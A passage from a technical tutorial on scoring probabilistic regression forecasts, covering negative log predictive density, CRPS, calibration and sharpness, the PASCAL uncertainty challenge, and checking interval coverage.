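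Every proper score splits in this way. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) defines a score's entropy as the expected penalty for forecasting the true distribution, and its divergence as the extra penalty for forecasting anything else. For NLPD and a normal truth with standard deviation $\sigma$, the entropy is $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, which is 1.419 in the test case. The entropy is unknown on real data, so an NLPD value alone can't show how much a better model could reduce it. Two models' expected scores can still be compared, because the entropy cancels in their difference.

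The divergence also penalises a forecast for ignoring useful information. In the earlier weather example, the climatological and ideal forecasters are both calibrated, but their expected NLPDs are 1.766 and 1.419, so the sharper, ideal forecast scores better by 0.347.

Propriety means that no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) describes this guarantee as one that holds in the long run, and it can fail badly on single outcomes. A model that states half the true standard deviation scores better than the true distribution whenever the error is smaller than 0.68 true standard deviations, which is about half the time. It scores worse on average because it loses much more on large errors than it gains on small ones.

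### Only the density at the outcome counts

NLPD depends only on the predictive density at the observed outcome. Ehm and Gneiting (2011) call a score local if it depends only on the predictive density in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of the outcome. The log score is their most prominent example. The Hyvärinen score is also local, but it uses the density's derivatives at the outcome as well as its value there.

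*Nonparametric Probabilistic Regression with Coarse Learners* (Lucena, 2022) shows that a local score ignores how close the rest of the probability is to the true outcome. In its example, the outcome falls in one of ten ordered classes, and the true class is 2. Two forecasts both give class 2 a probability of 0.2. The first puts another 0.4 on the neighbouring class 3, while the second puts only 0.1 there and more on distant classes. Both score $-\log 0.2=1.609$. Lucena considers the second forecast intuitively worse and proposes a loss that also gives credit for probability near the true class. With one choice of weights, the first forecast scores 1.008 and the second 1.285.

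Whether locality is a defect depends on what the score is for. If the score is meant to show which forecast the evidence supports, it is hard to see why probabilities for prices that did not occur should matter. But if a small error does less harm than a large one, as is usually the case with prices, a local score leaves out something the user cares about.

Putting probability in the wrong place still worsens the score, because the density must integrate to 1. If a model puts 10 percent of its probability on impossible values and is otherwise exactly right, its density at every possible value is 90 percent of the correct density. This worsens its score by $-\log 0.9=0.105$ on every outcome.

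*Exploring Prediction Uncertainty in Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Beck, Specia and Cohn, 2016) gives a real example. The task was to predict how long a professional translator would need, per word, to correct a machine translation. An ordinary Gaussian process gives some probability to negative times. On 2,525 French-English sentences, it had an NLPD of 1.039, while a version that modelled the logarithm of the time had 0.855. The mean absolute errors were 0.491 and 0.493, so the improvement did not show in the point predictions. Beck and colleagues attribute it mainly to no longer putting probability on negative times. An otherwise perfect model would lose the same 0.184 by putting about 17 percent of its probability there.

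### The expected penalty for a wrong standard deviation

In the test case the average squared error is 1 and the stated standard deviation is $k$, so the Gaussian formula gives an expected NLPD of

$$\tfrac12\log 2\pi+\log k+\frac{1}{2k^2}.$$

At $k=1$ this is $\tfrac12\log 2\pi+\tfrac12$, the entropy. Subtracting it leaves the divergence,

$$D(k)=\log k+\frac{1}{2k^2}-\frac12.$$

Its derivative, $1/k-1/k^3$, is negative below $k=1$ and positive above, so the only minimum is at $k=1$, where the predicted standard deviation is correct. The table compares models that understate the standard deviation by some factor with models that overstate it by the same factor. The penalties are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

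| Factor | Too narrow | Penalty | Too wide | Penalty | Ratio of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $k=0.91$ | 0.0097 | $k=1.1$ | 0.0085 | 1.14 |
| 1.25 | $k=0.8$ | 0.058 | $k=1.25$ | 0.043 | 1.35 |
| 2 | $k=0.5$ | 0.807 | $k=2$ | 0.318 | 2.54 |
| 4 | $k=0.25$ | 6.11 | $k=4$ | 0.918 | 6.66 |
| 20 | $k=0.05$ | 196.5 | $k=20$ | 2.50 | 78.7 |

The Gaussian score penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence because of how its two terms change with the forecast standard deviation. Halving the correct standard deviation lowers the width term by $\log 2=0.693$ but raises the average error term from 0.5 to 2, so the score worsens by 0.807. Doubling it raises the width term by 0.693 and lowers the average error term from 0.5 to 0.125, so the score worsens by 0.318. Widening the forecast can never lower the average error term by more than 0.5, but narrowing it can raise that term without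 limit. If the forecast standard deviation is $k$ times the correct one, the penalty grows like $1/(2k^2)$ for very small $k$ and only like $\log k$ for very large $k$.

NLPD averages over the outcomes that actually occur, so it heavily penalizes a forecast that assigns very low density to a region where outcomes fall. Averaging over the forecast instead gives the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=-\log k+k^2/2-\tfrac12$, and the two penalties swap, becoming 0.318 for $k=0.5$ and 0.807 for $k=2$.

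For small errors the asymmetry almost disappears. With $u=\log k$, so that equal factors in either direction become $u$ and $-u$, the series for the exponential gives

$$D=u+\tfrac12e^{-2u}-\tfrac12=u^2-\tfrac23u^3+\tfrac13u^4-\dots$$

The leading term is the same for $u$ and $-u$, so the asymmetry comes from the cubic term, whose share of the penalty shrinks in proportion to $u$. The penalties for a model that is 10 percent too narrow and one that is 10 percent too wide differ by about 0.001 nats, which is smaller than the sampling noise in almost any test set. The lower penalty for excess width matters in practice only when the scale is wrong by a large factor.

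The expected penalties also don't show how unevenly individual outcomes contribute. At $k=0.5$, the 4.6 percent of outcomes more than two true standard deviations from the mean contribute 45 percent of the penalty. This makes estimates of a large overconfidence penalty noisy. The average score difference from the true model reaches twice its standard error at about 28 test points for $k=0.5$ and about 11 for $k=2$, even though the penalty at $k=2$ is less than half as large.

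On a single outcome, either kind of model can come out ahead. Beck and colleagues put it this way: between two equally wrong predictions NLPD penalises the overconfident one more, and when predictions are close to the truth it penalises the underconfident one. The Gaussian formula shows where the switch happens. For two models with the same mean and standard deviations $\sigma_1<\sigma_2$, the narrower one scores better when the error $e$ satisfies

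$$e^2<\frac{2\log(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)}{1/\sigma_1^2-1/\sigma_2^2}.$$

For the two models that predicted the prices of five houses with standard deviations of 4,000 and 12,000 dollars, the model with the smaller standard deviation scores better when the error is below about 6,300 dollars and worse when it is above. Four of the five errors were below that threshold.

So far the predicted mean has been correct. If it is off by $\delta$ true standard deviations, the expected penalty becomes

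$$\log k+\frac{1+\delta^2}{2k^2}-\frac12,$$

and the best scale factor is $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. A model whose mean is off by one standard deviation loses 0.500 if it states the noise correctly, and 0.347 if it widens to $k=1.41$. The score therefore rewards a stated standard deviation that matches the model's own RMSE. A wide model with poor means can be honest about its errors, and a narrow model with equally poor means can be overconfident even though it has the noise exactly right.

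### The same test with CRPS

It would be easy to conclude that proper scores in general go easier on wide forecasts. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the other common score for predicted distributions of a number, shows that they don't. For a forecast with cumulative distribution function $F$, it is

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(t)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le t\}\right)^2dt,$$

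where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y\le t\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $t$ and 0 otherwise. Each threshold $t$ poses a yes-or-no question, such as whether the house will sell for at most 140,000 dollars. The forecast answers with a probability, and the squared difference between that probability and the true answer is the penalty. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* builds a score for ordered categories by summing such squared differences, and CRPS does the same over a continuous range. Lower is better, and the score has the units of the outcome. If a forecast puts all its probability on one value, CRPS is the absolute error.

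CRPS is also proper. If $G$ is the true distribution function, the expected squared difference at threshold $t$ is $(F(t)-G(t))^2+G(t)(1-G(t))$. Only the first term depends on the forecast, so the expected CRPS exceeds its minimum by $\int(F-G)^2\,dt$, which is zero only when the two distributions agree.

For a normal truth, Fishkov and colleagues give the smallest attainable expected CRPS as $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.564 in the test case. A forecast with scale factor $k$ exceeds this by

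$$C(k)=\frac{\sqrt{2(1+k^2)}-k-1}{\sqrt{\pi}}.$$

The excess is 0.046 for $k=0.5$ and 0.092 for $k=2$, in units of the true standard deviation, so the wide forecast now has exactly twice the excess of the narrow one. The formula implies $C(1/k)=C(k)/k$, so overstating the standard deviation by a factor of $k$ gives $k$ times the excess of understating it by the same factor. For a factor of 1.25, the excess is 0.0063 for the narrow model and 0.0078 for the wide one. For small errors, the leading term is again symmetric, about $0.14u^2$.

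The order reverses because a narrow forecast's excess CRPS is bounded. As $k$ shrinks to zero, the forecast becomes a single number, its CRPS approaches the mean absolute error of 0.798, and the excess approaches 0.234. A wide forecast's excess is unbounded and eventually grows in proportion to $k$.

The comparison between over- and underconfidence depends, though, on how one matches the two errors. Ratios are the natural choice for a scale, but one could instead compare a standard deviation that is too small by half the true value, $k=0.5$, with one that is too large by the same amount, $k=1.5$. The NLPD penalties are then 0.807 and 0.128, and the CRPS penalties are 0.046 and 0.028. Both scores penalize the narrow model more, by a factor of 6.3 for NLPD but only 1.6 for CRPS.

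The five houses show how far apart the scores can be in practice. For a normal forecast with $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$,

$$\text{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. On the house that sold 24,000 dollars above its predicted mean, the wide model A scores 17.4 and the narrow model B scores 21.7, in thousands of dollars. Over all five houses the averages are 6.16 and 6.25, almost a tie. NLPD had put model A ahead by 2.46 nats.

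The treatment of over- and underconfidence also depends on the score for yes-or-no forecasts. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies rewards for language models that state how likely their answers are to be right. It defines a miscalibration penalty as the expected reward lost by stating a confidence $c$ instead of the true probability $p$, and calls it an overconfidence penalty when $c>p$ and an underconfidence penalty when $c<p$. The reward schemes fall on a spectrum from overconfidence to underconfidence. A reward based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), has no bias in either direction because its penalty is proportional to $(c-p)^2$.

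CRPS is not a neutral choice. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, recommends always including the log score in an evaluation, because transforming the outcome can change how other scores rank forecasts. For example, two very narrow forecasts for a house that sells for 140,000 dollars might be centred on 100,000 and 190,000. CRPS is close to the absolute error for such forecasts, so in dollars the first scores better, with an error of 40,000 against 50,000. On the logarithm of price the errors are 0.336 and 0.305, so the second scores better. The difference in NLPD between two forecasts is the same on either scale, just as it is under a change of units.

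### The PASCAL challenge

A competition did much to spread the use of NLPD in machine learning. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quinonero Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006) describes the contest, which the European research network PASCAL ran to test whether learning algorithms could produce good probabilistic predictions as well as good point predictions. The organisers scored point predictions with traditional losses and probabilistic predictions with losses they proposed. Twenty groups entered before the deadline in December 2004, and the results were discussed at a workshop in Southampton in April 2005.

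The contest had two classification tasks and three regression tasks, named Outaouais, Gaze and Stereopsis. In *Lessons Learned in the Challenge*, Kohonen and Suomela (2005) report that Outaouais had 37 input variables and about 29,000 training cases. They came first on Outaouais, second on Gaze and last on Stereopsis, and later criticised NLPD for its locality.

Beck and colleagues trace the use of NLPD as a measure of predictive quality to the organisers' chapter, and note that researchers have since adopted it widely for Gaussian processes and other probabilistic models. The logarithmic score itself is half a century older. In 2006, Gavin Cawley ran a separate competition on environmental data that also used NLPD on a withheld test set. *Variable noise and dimensionality reduction for sparse Gaussian processes* (2012) reports first place in that competition on a temperature dataset with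 106 inputs. *Nuclear-physics-guided Gaussian Processes* (2026) still reports NLPD alongside RMSE.

The challenge chapter is also a standard citation for the warning that the log score, although proper, can over-emphasise tail probabilities. *Evaluation of Predictive Uncertainty*, in the documentation for the Lightning UQ Box software library, repeats the warning and cites the chapter. At $k=0.5$, for example, 4.6 percent of outcomes produce 45 percent of the penalty.

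The choice of score affects what a careful entrant should submit. Suppose an entrant knows the mean of a house's price, thinks the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 8,000 or 18,000 dollars, and must submit a single normal distribution. Under NLPD, the best variance is the average of the two possible variances, which gives a standard deviation of about 13,900 dollars, more than the 13,000 average of the two possible standard deviations. Under CRPS, the best standard deviation is about 12,500 dollars, which is below that average.

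## When a better score does not mean better uncertainty

Because NLPD is a proper score, a model with a lower NLPD than another on the same test set probably has predictive distributions that are closer to the true ones on average, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. People often conclude that its uncertainty estimates are also better, but a distribution can get closer to the true one for reasons that have little to do with whether its spread matches the model's errors.

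### Accuracy and calibration in one number

*Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration* (2026) splits the expected score into parts that show how this happens. Let $Q$ be the distribution a model issues for input $X$, and let $P_{Y|Q}$ be the distribution of outcomes over all the cases in which the model issues that same forecast. For a proper score with divergence $d$ and entropy $H$,

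$$\mathbb{E}[S(Q,Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[d(P_{Y|Q},Q)\right]}_{\text{calibration error}}+\underbrace{I(Y;X\mid Q)}_{\text{lack of sharpness}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[H(P_{Y|X})\right]}_{\text{irreducible noise}}.$$

Calibration error compares each forecast $Q$ with the distribution of outcomes when the model issues that forecast, $P_{Y|Q}$. It is zero when $Q=P_{Y|Q}$, a condition known as auto-calibration. This is stricter than requiring 90 percent of all outcomes to fall below their predicted 90 percent quantiles, because errors in some forecasts can't cancel errors in others. Lack of sharpness is the information about the outcome that the inputs contain and the forecast leaves out, $\mathbb{E}[H(P_{Y|Q})-H(P_{Y|X})]$. A model can't become sharper in this sense just by shrinking its stated standard deviation, because that adds no information about the outcome.

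By the definition of divergence, replacing each forecast $Q$ with $P_{Y|Q}$ lowers the expected score by the calibration error. The remaining expected score is the average entropy of $P_{Y|Q}$, which exceeds the noise by the lack of sharpness.

An overconfident model can score better than a calibrated one. Suppose the full set of inputs determines a house's price up to normal noise with a standard deviation of 12,000 dollars. Model C lacks the house's condition as an input, which adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 16,000 dollars. Its total error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{12^2+16^2}=20$ thousand dollars, and it predicts exactly this standard deviation. Model D has the condition as an input and predicts the right mean, but it predicts a standard deviation of only 8,000 dollars.

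| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Stated standard deviation (thousands) | 20 | 8 |
| RMSE (thousands) | 20 | 12 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.22 |
| Lack of sharpness | 0.51 | 0 |
| Irreducible noise | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| Expected NLPD | 4.41 | 4.12 |
| Coverage of 90 percent intervals | 90% | 73% |

Model D wins by 0.29 nats, although more than a quarter of prices fall outside its 90 percent intervals.

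Model D's better score is defensible, because the model is closer to the truth and its fault is easier to repair. Multiplying its standard deviations by 1.5 lowers its NLPD to 3.90, whereas improving model C requires new data about the houses. *Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration* proves the general result that replacing every $Q$ with $P_{Y|Q}$ removes the calibration error and leaves the lack of sharpness unchanged. Model D is therefore the better starting point for someone who can recalibrate, but model C is better for a lender who has to use the intervals without recalibrating them.

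Part of the calibration error of Gaussian forecasts is quick to compute. If $r$ is the mean squared pull, the best common rescaling multiplies every standard deviation by $\sqrt{r}$ and lowers NLPD by $\tfrac12(r-1-\log r)$. Model D has $r=2.25$, so the reduction is 0.22, which is its whole calibration error. Real models usually also have calibration errors that a common factor can't correct, and this reduction doesn't include them.

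Kelen, Jung and Benczúr make the same complaint about published comparisons in *Quantification vs. Reduction*, a 2025 workshop poster labelled as work in progress. A new method can lower its NLPD by making smaller errors without describing them any better, and they question how much reported progress comes from this. Their simplest case has no noise, so the only uncertainty is the model's own error. If that error is normal with standard deviation $r$, and the predicted standard deviation is also $r$, the expected NLPD is $1.419+\log r$. Halving both lowers the NLPD by 0.69, with perfect calibration before and after. A model with half its rival's RMSE could even predict a standard deviation only 52 percent as large as its own RMSE and still tie with a perfectly calibrated rival, although its 90 percent intervals would cover only about 61 percent of outcomes.

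Kelen and colleagues argue that the theory of proper scores doesn't apply here, because the target distribution changes whenever the model does. That seems too strong. The theory compares forecasts with the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, which is the same for every model. The distribution of the errors does change with the model, and this matters for the separate question of whether a model's predicted uncertainty matches the size of its errors.

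They also find that uncertainty about the variance has almost no effect on scores. If a model averages over normal distributions with the same mean and different variances, the variance of the result is the average of those variances, and uncertainty about the variance changes only the shape. For example, a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom is an average of this kind. With a standard deviation of 1, it has an entropy of 1.335, compared with 1.419 for the normal distribution. So even considerable uncertainty about the variance changes the best attainable score by only 0.08, and a method that got better at expressing this uncertainty would improve its NLPD only slightly.

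The recalibration experiment in *Nonparametric Distribution Regression Re-calibration* shows the conflict on real data. It used nine standard regression datasets from the UCI repository, a bike-sharing dataset and a synthetic one with two-peaked outcomes, each with 20 train-test splits. The four base models were a random forest that predicts distributions, a neural network with a mixture output, a Bayesian version of that network, and a network with a single Gaussian output. The proposed method finds calibration cases with similar forecasts and uses a weighted set of their outcomes as the new forecast. This set has no density, and the overall score was CRPS rather than NLPD.

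A kernel test of auto-calibration at the 5 percent level generally rejected the original models and two earlier recalibration methods, but not the new method, on most datasets apart from the very small ones. A weaker test, which checks calibration only over all forecasts pooled, favoured an older method designed to meet that condition.

The most telling comparison is between training on the calibration data and using it to recalibrate. For the Gaussian network on bike sharing, the extra training lowered CRPS by 5.0 percent and recalibration lowered it by 2.3 percent. On the power-plant data, extra training lowered CRPS by 1.8 percent and recalibration raised it by 0.4 percent. Yet models given the extra training data still generally failed the auto-calibration test, so choosing by overall score would often have meant choosing a miscalibrated model. Extra training didn't always give the better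 score. On the naval dataset, it raised the same network's CRPS by 10 percent, while recalibration lowered it by 58 percent. The smallest test set had only 31 points, so passing the auto-calibration test there is weak evidence of calibration.

*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (Xiong, Lind and colleagues, 2024) compares an ensemble of five networks with an energy-based model, which learns an unnormalised density, on four synthetic datasets. NLPD and calibration error ranked the models differently on one dataset, where the test data filled a gap in the training data. The energy-based model had the lower NLPD, 31.2 against 36.4, but twice the calibration error, 0.030 against 0.015. Both models were very bad, since the true distribution scored an NLPD of −1.6. The paper's calibration error depends only on the predicted cumulative probability at each outcome, so a miss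 of 50 standard deviations counts about the same as a miss of 5, whereas in a Gaussian NLPD the larger miss counts a hundred times as much.

### One bad miss

An error of $z$ predicted standard deviations adds $z^2/2$ to a Gaussian score, so a six-sigma error adds 18 nats. In a test set of 500 points, that one error raises the average by 0.036 nats, about as much as understating every standard deviation by 16 percent. The table compares a standard normal forecast with a Student-t forecast that has four degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation.

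| Miss, in standard deviations | Gaussian | Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 3.38 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 4.90 |
| 6 | 18.92 | 8.00 |
| 12 | 72.92 | 11.36 |

If the errors are normal, the Student-t forecast raises the negative log predictive density by an average of 0.043 nats per point relative to the normal forecast. It lowers the score by 10.9 nats on a six-sigma miss, so one such miss in about 250 points offsets the increase. Normal errors would produce one in roughly 500 million points.

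Kohonen and Suomela came last on the Stereopsis task of the PASCAL challenge because of a single point. They guessed that the data came from a video camera filming a target moving over a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. They sorted the points into ten distance classes, fitted a surface within each class, and submitted Gaussian forecasts around those surfaces. The classification had worked on every validation point, with large margins, so they treated it as certain. On the test set, 499 of 500 predictions were good, and one point went into the wrong class.

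If the wrong surface lay 40 stated standard deviations from the outcome, for example, that point alone would add 800 nats to the total loss, or 1.6 to the test-set average. Mixing 1 percent of a flat distribution, 100 standard deviations wide, into every forecast would add about 0.01 nats to the loss on a good prediction and limit the loss on the bad one to 9.2.

The poor score was a fair judgement of what the two had submitted, since their forecasts gave practically no probability to an event that happened once in 500 cases. It is a much less reliable basis for ranking the methods, because in a different sample of 500 points the error might have occurred three times or not at all.

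*Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* points out that the test average converges to its expected value whenever that value is finite, even if the model is wrong. The paper also gives an approximate 95 percent interval for that value, the average plus or minus $2\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ individual scores. The blog post *Prediction Competitions* therefore overstates its general objection to the log loss in Gavin Cawley's contest, which had test sets of 1,000 to 7,000 points, when it calls the loss "never convergent" because it can be infinite.

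This interval requires the scores to have finite variance, which for Gaussian forecasts means that the outcomes must have a finite fourth moment. Student-t errors with four degrees of freedom have an infinite fourth moment, so the average score still converges but its reported standard error is unreliable. Heavy-tailed data are also where one would most want a reliable standard error.

Reporting the comparison with and without the few worst-scoring points shows whether the ranking depends on them. If it does, the analyst should examine them. They should not be dropped permanently, because a trimmed log score is no longer proper and favours forecasts that are too narrow.

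### Spikes on repeated values

NLPD has no lower limit, so when some outcomes repeat exactly, a model can keep lowering its average score by putting a narrower and narrower spike of probability on a repeated value. Suppose 2 percent of houses sell for exactly 150,000 dollars, and for every house a model moves 1 percent of its probability into a very narrow spike at that price. Its score on every other outcome gets worse by 0.01. With prices in thousands of dollars and a spike $10^{-9}$ wide, a sale at 150,000 dollars scores about −16. Each further thousandfold narrowing lowers the average over all houses by 0.14, and only the computer's precision limits how narrow the spike can get.

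Kohonen and Suomela did this openly on the Gaze task, whose targets were whole numbers between 122 and 1,000. They started from a Gaussian forecast, divided it into six brackets, and replaced the highest bracket with peaks on the integers. Each peak was $2\times10^{-13}$ wide with a density of $1.5\times10^{10}$, giving it a probability of 0.003. The same probability would score 5.81 if it were spread evenly over one unit, but it scores −23.43 in a peak. Each integer's probability is the same in both cases, so the gain of 29 nats reflects only the knowledge that the outcome is a whole number.

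The proof that NLPD is proper assumes that the outcome has a density, so it doesn't cover outcomes that take a single value with positive probability. No best forecast exists for those outcomes, because a narrower spike at that value always scores better. A model can learn such a spike without anyone intending it. For example, a neural network with a mixture output can lower its training loss without limit by shrinking one component onto a repeated target.

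Kohonen and Suomela concluded that propriety is good but not enough, since many scores are proper, and proposed using CRPS instead of NLPD or alongside it. CRPS can't fall below zero, and it depends on the cumulative distribution function, which the Gaze peaks change by at most 0.0015 at any point. It rewards probability placed near the outcome. It can also score a finite set of simulated values without smoothing.

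Local scores have a good defence, though. In a talk on weather forecasts, Broecker (2004) considers a gambler at "weather roulette" who divides all their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to the forecast probabilities. Each round multiplies the money by the probability of what happened times the odds paid, so its growth rate is the average log probability plus a term that depends only on the odds. The growth rates of two gamblers who face the same odds therefore differ by exactly the difference in their average log scores. If two gamblers had bet on very narrow price ranges for the earlier five houses, the one using model A would have multiplied their money by about 11.7 times as much per house as the one using model B. Money placed near the right answer pays nothing, so distance doesn't matter in this problem. Broecker also notes that the log score is the only smooth proper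 score for continuous forecasts that is strictly local, meaning that it uses only the density at the outcome.

The gambler bets on ranges, and no bookmaker would pay out on a density. This suggests a repair that keeps the log score. If the outcomes were recorded to the nearest $h$, score the probability of the recorded bin,

$$-\log\left[F\left(y+\tfrac{h}{2}\right)-F\left(y-\tfrac{h}{2}\right)\right].$$

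The result can't be negative, and a Gaze peak scores 5.81 whatever its width. When the density is smooth over a bin, this score is close to the ordinary score minus $\log h$, so the differences between models without spikes barely change. It is the usual log score for categories and remains proper for the bin probabilities.

The bin width has to match how people recorded the data, and an evaluator should fix it before seeing any scores. If sellers round prices to multiples of 5,000 dollars but the bins are 1,000 dollars wide, a model that puts probability only on those multiples gains up to $\log 5=1.61$ nats. That gain is limited, and it is deserved because the model has learned a real pattern in the prices. An evaluator who also wants to give credit for probability near the observed value can use the ranked logarithmic score, which scoringrules documents for ordered categories. It sums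 the log penalties for predicting whether the outcome exceeds each threshold.

### Posterior approximations and point predictions

Researchers often use test log-likelihood to judge how well a fast algorithm approximates a Bayesian posterior. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* shows with small examples that one approximation can score better than another yet match the posterior less closely.

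In one example, 100 observations come from a straight line whose noise variance grows with the input and averages about 1.8. The fitted model assumes a constant noise variance of 1. Its exact posterior gives a 95 percent credible interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07, so the slope is clearly positive. Artificially inflating the variance of an accurate approximation to this posterior improved the score on 10,000 new points with each inflation tried. The best-scoring version gives an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, which includes zero and so no longer shows that the input matters. Its score was better because the overstated uncertainty about the slope widened the predictions, which compensated for the noise that the model left out.

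The same thing happens without deliberate inflation. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the parameter values an optimiser visits, and its user has to choose the optimiser's learning rate. The researchers used it to fit a linear model to 500 observations from a curved relationship, trying five learning rates. The largest rate gave the best test score but the worst approximation to the exact posterior. Its interval for the slope ran from −4.46 to 0.74, while the exact interval ran from −1.96 to −1.79.

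Even with a correctly specified linear model and ten observations, some approximations that were wider than the exact posterior scored better than it did. With so few observations, the posterior can be centred some way from the true parameters, and widening it moderately then puts more probability near them. Widening it further made the score worse.

In each case the score measured the distance between the predictive distribution and the process that generates the data, not the distance between the approximate and exact posteriors. The paper acknowledges that the two comparisons should converge with enough data and a correct model, but adds that essentially every real analysis uses a misspecified model. For someone who only wants predictions, the inflated versions were real improvements.

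The paper's other examples compare NLPD with RMSE. A Gaussian process with a periodic pattern and a noise variance fixed at 1.6 recovers a noisy sine curve well, with an RMSE of 0.355. A second process misses the curve almost entirely, with an RMSE of 0.737, but has the better NLPD. If we ignore the small uncertainty about the function, the Gaussian formula gives the accurate model an NLPD of about 1.19, because its standard deviation of 1.26 is about 3.6 times its RMSE. The inaccurate model would score about 1.11 if its standard deviation matched its RMSE. With the same correction, the accurate model would score about 0.38. The model with the better uncertainty estimates has the better NLPD here, but a reader who took NLPD for a measure of accuracy would choose the wrong curve.

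NLPD and RMSE can rank models differently even with large samples and careful fitting. One experiment used 100,000 training points with noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. On 395,000 test points, a model with the right mean and normal noise had an NLPD of 1.420 and an RMSE of 1.000. A model with Laplace noise and a wrong, fixed intercept had a better NLPD, 1.389, but a worse RMSE, 1.025. Using the right noise distribution improved its NLPD by more than the wrong mean worsened it.

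Kohonen and Suomela's winning entry on Outaouais also had the best NLPD without the best mean squared error. Its NLPD was −0.88, against −0.65 for second place, but its mean squared error was 0.056, when some competitors had reached 0.038. They had found that 23 of the inputs divided the data into about 3,500 small groups, nearly all containing both training and test points. They predicted each target from its nearest neighbour in the group and added an error distribution measured from the training data. In their slides, they ask whether they had modelled the phenomenon or abused the dataset. A test score can't show which, because the test points came from the same groups.

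Test log-likelihood remains a sound way to choose between predictive distributions when prediction is the goal, the outcomes have a density, and the test set is large enough for the difference in scores to exceed its sampling error. It is a poor way to rank posterior approximations. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* suggests comparing those with long simulation runs, or checking them on models whose posterior has an exact formula. If the goal is an accurate mean, squared error measures that directly, and the Dawid–Sebastiani score covers the mean and variance together. A good log score doesn't guarantee that either is accurate. Moving 1 percent of a perfect forecast's probability to a point 10,000 standard deviations away worsens the log score by only 0.01 nats but shifts the predicted mean by 100 standard deviations.

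## Checking the coverage of 68, 90 and 95 percent intervals

Unlike NLPD, interval coverage doesn't reward accuracy, and because it is a percentage, it means the same whatever the units of the outcome.

### The procedure

At a nominal level $p$, the check takes four steps:

1. For each test case, take the $(1-p)/2$ quantile of the predictive distribution as the lower limit $L_i$ and the $(1+p)/2$ quantile as the upper limit $U_i$. For 90 percent, these are the 5 and 95 percent quantiles.
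2. Mark the outcome as inside if $L_i\le y_i\le U_i$, and as outside otherwise.
3. Divide the number inside by the number of test cases $n$. This gives the empirical coverage $\hat c$.
4. Compare $\hat c$ with $p$. A lower value suggests an overconfident model and a higher value a conservative one.

For a normal predictive distribution, the interval limits are $\mu_i\pm z_p\sigma_i$, where $z_p$ is 0.994, 1.645 and 1.960 for 68, 90 and 95 percent. Coverage is therefore the fraction of errors that lie within $\pm z_p$ after each is divided by its stated standard deviation. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) computes coverage this way, using a total variance that includes the noise.

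The errors for the five houses from earlier were +4, −6, +2, −3 and +24 thousand dollars. Model A predicted a standard deviation of 12 thousand dollars and model B predicted 4 thousand.

| | 68 percent | 90 percent | 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, half-width (thousands) | 11.9 | 19.7 | 23.5 |
| Model A, houses inside | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Model B, half-width (thousands) | 4.0 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
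| Model B, houses inside | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

House 1's price falls 22 dollars outside model B's 68 percent interval. The two models have the same coverage at 90 and 95 percent, although model A's NLPD is better by 2.46 nats. House 5 counts as one miss for each model, whether the error is two stated standard deviations or six. A single enormous error therefore lowers coverage no more than any other miss, so good coverage doesn't rule one out.

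Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Regression*, define the quantity that $\hat c$ estimates as the probability that $L(X)\le Y\le U(X)$, with both the input $X$ and the outcome $Y$ random. This probability is an average over all inputs, so intervals that are too wide for some houses can offset intervals too narrow for others.

### Central and highest-density intervals

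The procedure above uses central intervals, which leave equal probability on each side. A highest-density region instead contains every value whose predictive density exceeds a threshold chosen to give the region probability $p$. No region with that probability is smaller. For a normal distribution, the central interval and the highest-density region are the same.

Central intervals and highest-density regions differ when the predictive distribution is skewed. If a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, the central 90 percent interval runs from 0.05 to 3.00 hours and the highest-density region from 0 to 2.30 hours. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, prefers central intervals partly because they include the thin tail, which he calls more conservative. The central interval is longer, but both contain 90 percent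 of outcomes if the predictive distribution is right. Central intervals have a clearer advantage when the outcome is transformed. The quantiles of log price are the logarithms of the quantiles of price, so a central interval contains the same houses on either scale, while a highest-density region recomputed on the log scale can gain or lose some.

*Towards Instance-Wise Calibration* (2022) points out that highest-density regions can be much smaller than central intervals when a distribution has two peaks. In the earlier ensemble, two networks predict 110 and 160 thousand dollars, each with a standard deviation of 5. The central 90 percent interval of the mixture runs from 103.6 to 166.4 and includes the gap where almost no sales occur. The 90 percent highest-density region has two pieces, 101.8 to 118.2 and 151.8 to 168.2, with about half the total length. *Converting High-Dimensional Regression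 to High-Dimensional Conditional Density Estimation* (2017) uses highest-density regions for its coverage plots.

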